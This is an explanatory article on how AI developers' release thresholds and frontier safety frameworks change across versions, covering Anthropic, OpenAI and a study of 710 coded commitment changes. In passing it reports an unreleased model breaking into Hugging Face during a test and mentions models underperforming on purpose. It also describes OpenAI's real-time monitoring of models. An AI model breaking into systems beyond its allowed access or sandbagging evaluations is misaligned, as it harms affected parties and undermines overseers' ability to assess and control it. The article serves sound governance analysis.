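# How release thresholds for AI systems loosen over successive releases, and what keeps them in place

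## What is a readiness threshold, and how can one soften?

A readiness threshold is the result or level of evidence that determines whether an AI system may be released or needs more safeguards first. The companies that build the most capable models mostly set these thresholds themselves and revise them as new models arrive. Some revisions tighten a threshold or fix a flaw in it, while others allow the release of a model that the earlier version would have held back.

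AI developers set out their thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, in frontier safety frameworks. These published policies describe how a developer tests its most capable models for such risks and what it does about the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

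Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated threshold. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from an American think tank, gives an example. The "if", or tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model until it can. People who think the danger is remote can sign the same commitment as people who think it is close, because it requires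 little of them beyond testing. Their agreement depends on both the threshold and the required response staying the same.

The protective measures in the "then" part are called safeguards, and the risk that remains once they are in place is called residual risk. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text in AGORA), the signatories agreed to deploy a model only if they assess that residual risk would stay below their thresholds, and not to develop or deploy it if no mitigation can achieve that. Each company makes this assessment itself, and some present it as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

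A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.)

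Nobody can test such a threshold directly, because the test would involve novices making a weapon. Developers therefore run tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions on biology and chemistry. If a model does badly on these, the developer can argue that it would also fail the real task. This is called rule-out evidence. A good score removes that reason for thinking the model could not guide a novice through the real task, but does not prove that it could. The developer must then find a harder test or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

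In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold, so they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability, and it paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After further tests, the company concluded on 1 September that the model did meet that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

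### The five parts of a gate

A threshold is one of the five parts of a gate, which is the whole decision point. The other parts are the test, the rule for interpreting the evidence, the consequence, and the person or body that decides. Any of the five can soften while the other four stay fixed.

An invented developer wants to know whether its models can break into computer networks unaided. Its test has 100 simulated break-ins, and its four successive releases solve 12, 24, 37 and 48 of them. The threshold is 40, and the developer adds five points to every score to allow for measurement error. Releases 1 and 2 pass. Release 3 counts as 42, so the developer holds it back until safeguards are in place, and does the same with Release 4. Each row of the table gives a different history, in which the developer changes only one part of the gate after Release 2.

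| Part | Original gate | The one change | Release 3 | Release 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Ten attempts at each break-in | One attempt at each; scores drop to 26 and 33 | Goes out | Goes out |
| Threshold | 40 break-ins | 60 break-ins | Goes out | Goes out |
| Rule for reading the evidence | Score plus five points | Score alone | Goes out | Waits |
| Consequence | Release waits until an outside team has tried and failed to defeat the safeguards | Release goes ahead, and monitoring follows later | Goes out | Goes out |
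| Decider | A safety committee, which grants no exceptions | The head of product, who grants two | Goes out | Goes out |

Release 3 goes out in every row, with the same abilities. A reader who checked the published number would notice something only in the second row.

The test is perhaps the easiest part to soften by accident. The Carnegie Endowment primer points out that a model that seems to lack an ability may show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools, so the score depends on how hard the testers try. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities.

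The rule for reading the evidence sets the burden of proof. Under a cautious rule, the threshold counts as crossed unless the tests rule it out, and the rule may include a buffer so that safeguards become due when a model comes near the tripwire. Under a lenient rule, the threshold counts as crossed only once there is proof. The invented developer has a numerical threshold, but Bengio and colleagues note that real frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reports the criticism that reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. He also cites British government advice that thresholds should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model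 has met them. If the wording is less specific than that, a company can interpret it more leniently from one release to the next without changing the text.

In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it would do when a model reached a particular threshold. It dropped a pledge to stop training unless it could be certain of safety, and adopted more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

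At the chip company NVIDIA, a model's risk grade, from one to five, determines who must approve it. A grade-four model needs approval from a business unit leader, and a grade-five model needs approval from an independent committee. Grading a model four instead of five therefore moves the decision from the committee to someone with a product to ship. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

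*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar breakdown to compare successive versions of the frameworks. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure or consequence. His method covers the published text, so it could miss a cut from ten attempts to one, which might not appear in any framework. An outsider would have to look for that cut in the test reports that accompany each model.

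### Two directions of leniency

"Threshold" can mean two things, which soften in opposite directions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, distinguishes them in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The first is the capability threshold. The second, which the Forum calls an acceptable deployment threshold or residual risk threshold, applies to a model that has already crossed a capability threshold, and sets how safe the safeguards must make it before it can be released or trained further.

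A capability threshold softens when it rises, because a model must then be more capable to trigger it. A safety acceptance test softens when its pass mark falls. Suppose that the outside team in the invented example makes 200 attempts to defeat the safeguards, and that the release may go ahead if the safeguards stop at least 190. Lowering that figure to 170 would be more lenient, and so would raising the break-in threshold from 40 to 60. A headline that a developer has "raised its threshold" could therefore describe either a stricter or a looser standard.

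Developers add to the confusion by using the same label differently. At OpenAI, "High" describes what a model can do, and the company may release a High model once the safeguards are good enough. Meta assigns its levels by what the model could enable in its planned deployment, and a "High" rating rules out release.

Judging whether a gate has become stricter or softer requires looking at both thresholds. If the invented developer lowered its trigger from 40 break-ins to 30 and its pass mark from 190 stopped attacks to 170, the gate would become stricter for a model that solves 33 break-ins, which would now need safeguards. It would become softer for Release 3, whose safeguards stop 180 attacks, because the developer could now release it.

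A capability threshold can also move when its reference baseline changes. The baseline is the system or level against which the developer compares a new release. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. If the baseline were today's tools, including AI models, the same model would add less, so the threshold would in effect be higher even if the word "meaningful" stayed the same. Developers disagree about whether a baseline should stay fixed or change with the market.

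### Telling erosion from correction

Softening is any change that lets a system pass a threshold that would previously have stopped it or required more of it. The term is neutral and covers both correction, which rests on better evidence about the risk or the test, and erosion, which does not.

Some softening was always likely. The Seoul signatories wrote that their approaches might evolve with the science, and promised to publish the changes and the reasons for them. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates. A later essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) compares the early frameworks to a minimum viable product, a first version that a company tests and improves, and argues that this may be the best hope of getting workable practices soon enough. If so, some thresholds ought to move, and a few will turn out to have been too strict. But a company can make the same edit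 because it has learned something or because it is retreating from a commitment, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, suggest that change logs with reasons would help.

Four checks help with the sorting. They are a working device and not an established standard.

1. Did the reason for the change predate the result?
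2. Would the model in hand have failed the old criterion?
3. Has anyone shown that the replacement protects as well?
4. Did the developer disclose the change?

The same edit to a framework's text, raising the threshold from 40 break-ins to 60, can happen in different circumstances. In one case, the developer runs a trial months before it tests Release 3. The trial finds that novice attackers with a tool that solves 60 of the break-ins get no further into a practice network than novices without it, and the developer publishes the trial together with the new threshold. In the other case, Release 3 solves 37 of the break-ins when the launch date is near, and the developer adds the new threshold to the framework a week later.

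Timing separates them, because a result cannot have shaped a reason given before the result existed. A reason given afterward can still be valid. Engineers who read Release 3's attempts might find that fifteen of the simulated networks leave the password in an open file, which is a real fault even though the result exposed it. It would be reassuring if the developer then rescored all its releases on the repaired test, including the two that had passed.

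Release 3 would have failed the old criterion in both histories, so both changes softened the threshold in practice. Had the same change been made before Release 2, which solved 24, it would not have immediately let through a model that the old criterion blocked. That makes it less likely that the criterion was changed for convenience, though Release 3 would still have benefited. If a developer retires the old test along with the threshold, nobody can check whether a new release would have failed the old criterion, which is a good reason to run the old and new tests side by side for at least one release.

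Evidence about protection matters most, because its absence defines erosion. The trial with novices provides some, though a small trial could miss a real effect. If the developer replaces tested safeguards with later monitoring, it would have to show that the monitoring stops about as much misuse as the safeguards would have. Such studies are slow and expensive, and often nobody will know the answer. In that case, the other checks help an outsider judge how far to trust the developer's claims.

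Zhu's test for disclosure is strict. A change is fully disclosed only if someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment changed and in which direction. Zhu would code a notice that "we have updated our cyber thresholds" as only partially announced, because it omits the direction. If the account does not identify the change at all, the change is silent. Disclosing a change does not make it a correction. Anthropic published extensive reasoning for its February 2026 revision, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. Critics can therefore dispute the argument on its merits, but judging whether the new arrangement protects as well as the old pledge requires separate evidence.

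## What have developers changed in their published thresholds since 2023?

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frontier safety frameworks, and both have since rewritten theirs. Other developers borrow from these texts, so a change in one can spread. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI credited Anthropic for two kinds of report and Meta for some of the criteria.

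### Anthropic replaces fixed numbers with arguments

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 safeguards were for the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what such models would be able to do, but it promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.

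Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog that lists the earlier revisions and the company's reasons for them. The last two rows of the table compare version 3.0 with the previous version.

| Version | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests fixed in advance, with the board's approval | A case that the model is "sufficiently far" from each threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests change often |
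| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessment at least every three months | At least every six months | Frequent testing left too little time for better testing |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Ability to replicate and adapt unaided triggers stronger safeguards | The same ability triggers more evaluation | At the level first chosen, it does not call for ASL-3 |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Tests for the next level exist by the time models reach the current one | A review of all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
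| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security leaves out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A pledge "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Delay only in certain competitive situations | One company cannot keep the whole industry's risk low |
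| 3.0, February 2026 | AI research threshold: a model that can replace an entry-level researcher | A model that can fit two years of AI progress into one | None in the announcement |

Anthropic also removed two numbers in version 2.0. It had promised to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities during testing, and to keep a sixfold buffer between its current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic repeated its full assessment whenever a model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power, grew fourfold. A model at least sixfold short of a threshold would still be short of it after fourfold growth, so the next assessment should come before the model reaches the threshold. An outsider could check that arithmetic, but not the measurements behind it.

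Anthropic said the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. That is a fair reason to doubt that a sixfold buffer was right, but a weaker reason to have no number, since a company unsure how large a margin it needs could choose a larger one. In place of the buffer, Anthropic promised informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's results on the same tests. It still had to make an affirmative case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. A cautious company might make the same decisions under both rules, but a company in a hurry would find it easier to call a model "sufficiently far" away than to claim a sixfold margin it did not have.

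The longer interval between assessments looks more like a correction, because Anthropic's reason for it came from its own experience of testing. The change to the replication threshold is harder to judge, because Anthropic cites no study for it in the changelog and outsiders can rely only on the company's judgement. Anthropic said that it had set the original trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now thought the trigger too low. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development and began writing formal reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

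Anthropic had promised to write the next level's tests early, which obliged it to decide what would count as dangerous before it had a model that might qualify. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped that deadline. Anthropic has since promised instead to review the thresholds when it upgrades its safeguards, and by then a model has usually prompted the upgrade. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and split the AI research threshold into two levels.

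Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy weakened a safeguard but did not change the capability thresholds. Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of a model's safeguards, than through theft by an employee. A correction needs an argument about risk like this one, but the changelog contains no estimate to support it. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first activated ASL-3.

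### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures in place to keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, 2025). To keep that promise, it would have had to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, drops this promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

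In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that Anthropic was not lowering its existing mitigations, including its ASL-3 protections. However, the revision weakened the commitment to adopt stronger ones later. The release requirements for a model like those of early 2026 therefore stayed about the same, while those for more dangerous models became less firm.

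Anthropic has reduced the pause to a conditional delay, which it sets out in an appendix on competitors. The delay covers only models that the company calls highly capable, which are those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

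Suppose that Anthropic and two other companies are about to finish highly capable models, and that one of the other two has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so Anthropic may proceed without the strong argument. An unsafe release also seems most likely in this situation, because a careless competitor is close behind.

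Anthropic's old pledge required it to hold back a dangerous model unless it had adequate safeguards. The new pledge requires it to hold back only if it has good evidence about other companies, so a lack of that evidence now removes the requirement. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell which situation applies, and says it will use its best judgement.

Anthropic lists its recommendations to the industry in a table beside its own plans, and there is a gap between them. One row covers models that could significantly help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than anything in the past. Anthropic recommends that developers make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to steal such a model or jailbreak it reliably. It expects this to require roughly Security Level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute.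 Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by states. For its own models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

The revision also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment (making sure a model does what its developers intend), safeguards and policy. One goal was to start experimental research projects on information security. Another was to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats. Anthropic calls these public goals and "not hard commitments", but says it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach it. It is unusual for a developer to address erosion this directly, though "strive" still leaves the company free to weaken a goal it has missed.

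Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it must assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The reports cover all its publicly available models, as well as models in internal use that pose significant extra risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The policy does not oblige Anthropic to stop if it concludes in a report that a risk is serious.

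Anthropic also raised its threshold for AI research ability. According to Williams and Freund, the earlier threshold was a model able to do the whole job of an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The single threshold in version 3.0 is the two-years-in-one standard, previously the higher of two levels. Anthropic no longer promises the affirmative case, although its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. A model that could replace a junior researcher but not double the pace of the whole field would have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

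Removing the pause is the largest change in any version of the policy, and the four checks give a mixed result. On timing, Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels. If so, none of its models would have failed the old rule when Anthropic removed it. But Anthropic also says it could not tell in some cases whether a model had passed a threshold, so its claim about timing depends on how it interprets uncertain evidence.

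Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but Anthropic still could not tell whether it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This is evidence that thresholds are hard to apply. It does not show that a developer should give up pausing, because Anthropic had already dealt with the uncertainty by applying ASL-3 as a precaution in May 2025. It later reported that it had done so at reasonable cost.

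Anthropic's other reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements it could hardly meet alone. It pointed out that RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". These reasons concern the burden and feasibility of the promise. Anthropic also claimed that pausing alone could leave the world less safe by letting careless developers set the pace. That claim does concern risk, but it is a forecast, and Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen.

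Nobody has shown that the new arrangement protects as well as the old one. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pledge. They are less worried than some critics, because they doubted Anthropic would ever have paused and because earlier versions of the policy already allowed an exception. They also argue that if keeping a pledge would hurt a company, the company has a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. If they are right, the change removed less protection than a comparison of the two texts suggests.

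Anthropic disclosed the change, though more clearly in some places than in others. The policy's introduction describes the old commitment and explains why the company no longer makes it. The announcement never uses the word "pause" and refers to "more realistic unilateral commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, was plainer in a separate post quoted by Williams and Freund, where he called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. On the evidence so far, removing the commitment counts as erosion, because the only reason that could justify it is an untested forecast.

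Some later revisions have tightened the policy. In version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, Anthropic gave new powers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the company's directors. The trust can now request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Earlier that month, Anthropic reported meeting two Roadmap goals and replaced the one on security research with more detailed goals. The latest version appears to be 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as in force from 8 July, still includes the appendix on competitors.

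### OpenAI replaces its release ceiling

In its first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It graded each model once without safeguards and once with them, and the second grade determined whether it could deploy the model: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."

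OpenAI replaced this in April 2025. The right-hand column of the table shows whether each change appears in the company's changelog, which it presents as a list of key changes.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only at "medium" or below, after safeguards | A High model may go out if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Partly |
| High threshold for biology and chemistry | Help for experts with a "novel threat vector", or for people with basic training with any threat | Help for novices with "known biological or chemical threats" | Partly |
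| Critical threshold for cyberattack | Unknown flaws found and exploited "across all software projects" | The same "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | No |
| Persuasion | One of the four categories | Outside the framework | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of the weapons category | Research only, with no threshold | Yes |
| When to test | Among other times, at every ">2x effective compute increase" | Before releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold | No |
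| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations | Outside testing "when available and feasible" | No |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | Lower priority, in favour of continuous testing of safeguards | Yes |

The new release rule relies on a different way of testing safeguards. Under the 2023 method, OpenAI ran the same capability tests on the model before and after it added protections. A model that refuses to answer biology questions will score badly the second time, but that score may be weak evidence of whether a determined attacker could get around the refusals. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed. Instead, it lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, matches each to a safeguard, and sets a measure of how well that safeguard must work. Evidence that users cannot extract dangerous help, for instance, might include how much effort expert attackers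 needed or the results of a public contest to break the model.

This seems a better test, and OpenAI's reason for it did not depend on any particular model's score. The company also said that its models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cyberattack. So by its own assessment, it did not change the rule to release a model that the rule was blocking.

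The weak point of OpenAI's framework is that it never states how small a risk must be to count as "sufficiently minimized". The company's leaders decide, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and they held the same power in 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. An outside critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

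OpenAI disclosed the new method and said it had dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its work in practice. It did not mention that "medium" had been the ceiling on releases. Judged by the four checks, the change to the test is largely a correction, but removing the ceiling loosened the standard. OpenAI only partly disclosed that loosening, and nobody has shown that the new standard protects as well as the old one.

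The capability thresholds moved in both directions. In 2023, a model counted as High if it let an expert devise a new biological threat, even a weak one, because OpenAI considered this an early sign of worse to come. The 2025 definition of High covers only known threats, and the Critical definition covers only highly dangerous new ones, so a model that helps with a weak new threat now falls under neither. OpenAI also changed the rating for a model that anyone could use to make a known weapon from Critical to High. A High rating requires safeguards before release and security during development, but does not require OpenAI to stop developing the model.

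But OpenAI tightened its wording on cyberattack. Hardly any AI system could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", so the 2023 threshold would have been very hard to trigger. The newer wording, "many" well-protected systems, is easier to meet, and OpenAI described its Astra model in almost those terms when it rated the model Critical in September 2026. Astra might not have met that part of the 2023 definition, though a second part, on carrying out novel attacks from start to finish, is the same in both versions. OpenAI also introduced a fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical help. In 2023 it had compared models with "existing resources", which grow more powerful every year.

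OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the 2023 framework included persuasion under nearly the same definition, with "many individuals" in place of thousands, so the definition alone cannot explain the removal. The High level for persuasion in 2023 was a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which the company thought could dramatically affect elections. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its usage rules, its investigations of misuse and its guidelines for how models behave, none of which sets a level of ability at which it must delay a model's release.

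The company gave a more specific explanation for nuclear and radiological weapons. It said that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, the materials are hard to obtain, and nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It still judged the likely severity to be high and promised to prioritize nuclear risks in its research.

OpenAI split its autonomy category into several parts. It made self-improvement a separate category and moved the ability to replicate and survive unaided into research, because its account of how that ability could cause harm was not yet mature. Six months earlier, Anthropic had also stopped treating self-replication as an automatic trigger, but because its threshold was too low. In 2023, a High grade for autonomy under OpenAI's framework blocked release until safeguards brought the grade down to Medium. The specific guideline for a High grade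 in self-improvement now specifies only better security.

Several reductions in testing do not appear in the changelog. OpenAI previously promised to test at each doubling of effective compute, including during training, which gave outsiders a fixed interval. It now tests before releases, and during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI also notes in the 2025 document that models could gain new abilities with less additional training than before. That is a good reason not to rely on compute as the only trigger, but it does little to justify waiting until release, since abilities that need little training can arrive between two releases.

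OpenAI changed its approach to modified models in two ways. First, in 2023 it promised to test versions that it had fine-tuned, or trained further, for a particular kind of misuse, to see the worst an attacker could achieve. The 2025 text mentions such training only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI plans to publish, though the company still promises to test a version that rarely refuses, using the best tools it has. The second change concerns modified models that OpenAI releases. When it fine-tunes or compresses a model below the High level, or distils it by training a smaller model on its answers, a footnote states that the resulting model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that it has become significantly more capable. This is sensible if modified models seldom gain dangerous abilities, but OpenAI would need to test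 some of them to know whether that is true.

OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside scrutiny. In 2023 it wrote that independent third parties would audit its evaluations, at intervals set by its Safety Advisory Group, and that it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to its models. That promise was already hedged, since the worked examples assumed that OpenAI could find qualified auditors. In 2025 it promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decided that a release needed deeper testing, and only where possible. The 2025 version also omits the monthly risk reports to the board that the 2023 version promised.

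OpenAI also added requirements in 2025. Before it uses a model with High cyberattack ability widely inside the company, it must now have safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. The critic singled out this attention to internal use as a clear improvement. OpenAI also promised written reports on each relevant model's capabilities and safeguards, a review of the framework at least once a year, and a process for employees who suspect a violation. If a model underperforms on purpose and OpenAI cannot overcome the problem, the company has committed to using a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

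### OpenAI's rewrite of 2026

OpenAI's 2025 framework did not yet specify the safeguards that a Critical model would need. Until it did, OpenAI's guideline was to "halt further development" of any model at that level. The company expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that the document, most of which it dated to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announcement came after OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cyberattack, and after another of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. Three months before the announcement, when it presented a separate document on its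 legal duties, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the update it had expected to make to its framework. On 1 September it rated Astra, the first Critical model, under the existing framework, and its post linked to the April 2025 version. The post also sets out standards for the safeguards that critical capabilities require, which someone who compared only versions of the framework would not find.

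Some practices changed before the published text did, and these changes point toward stricter rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI now monitors the internal activity of its most capable models as they produce each token, or fragment of text, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI requires it in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its Sol model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company also said it would build in security and alignment safeguards earlier in development, the Free Press Journal reported.

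OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, describes protections at three stages. The company confines models to isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff begin to use them, and guards against misuse and misbehaviour after public release. The 2023 framework also covered development, but it made public release depend on a single grade. The text of the new framework will determine whether each stage has a firm threshold.

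## Do the changes add up to a loosening trend?

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some commitments and tightened others, so a reader could pick examples to show a trend in either direction. Finding the overall direction requires comparing every commitment in each old version with the new text. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, published such a comparison in September 2026. He gathered 43 framework files from the twelve developers with published frameworks, along with the changelogs, announcements and redlines in which they explained their revisions. Five had published only one version, which left seven to compare: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company.

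### Most revised commitments became weaker

Zhu traced twelve revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries. He counted any sentence in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may". For each commitment in the old version, he looked for the passage in the new version that covered the same subject. He coded the commitment as retained if nothing material had changed, and otherwise as strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Relocated commitments now appeared only in another document or in a list of recommendations. He coded a new commitment as added if it had no counterpart in the old version.

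Microsoft, for example, weakened its promise to discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. Some codes depend on a single word. If a developer drops an item from a list that begins with "including", Zhu codes the change as a narrower scope, but if the list begins with "for example", he codes no change.

Zhu found material changes to 306 of the 536 commitments in the old versions. Developers had weakened, removed or relocated 230 of those 306 (75%). The table lists the revisions by date, and its last column gives the share of all changes, including additions, that the developer did not fully announce.

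| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
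| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the twelve revisions. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, Meta's revision of the same month, and a small xAI revision in December 2025. Leaving out any one of the seven companies gives a share of weakenings between 67% and 78%, so the result does not depend on any single company. OpenAI (94%) and Anthropic (88%) had the highest shares, and Meta (46%) was the only developer below half.

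The share was slightly lower in 2026 than before, so developers show no sign of loosening their texts at a growing rate. But they repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds, as Anthropic had done in 2024. Google DeepMind dropped the example of a doubling in speed from its threshold for AI research, and xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest.

### New commitments change the balance

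The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. With those included, there were about 480 material changes (Zhu's table and text differ by one), and 48% of them were weakenings, slightly fewer than strengthenings and additions combined. A third of the additions came from Meta's revision, and without Meta the share of weakenings would be 55%.

It is hard to say how much an added commitment should count. A developer that replaced a promise to pause with three promises to publish reports would have two more commitments than before, but nothing in its framework would now stop a dangerous release. However, a new threshold for a risk the old version did not cover does tighten the framework, and the 75% figure excludes it.

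Of the 536 earlier commitments, about 43% stayed materially unchanged in the next version, another 43% were weakened or removed from the framework, and 14% were strengthened. Readers could use these rates as a starting point for judging how far to rely on a commitment published today.

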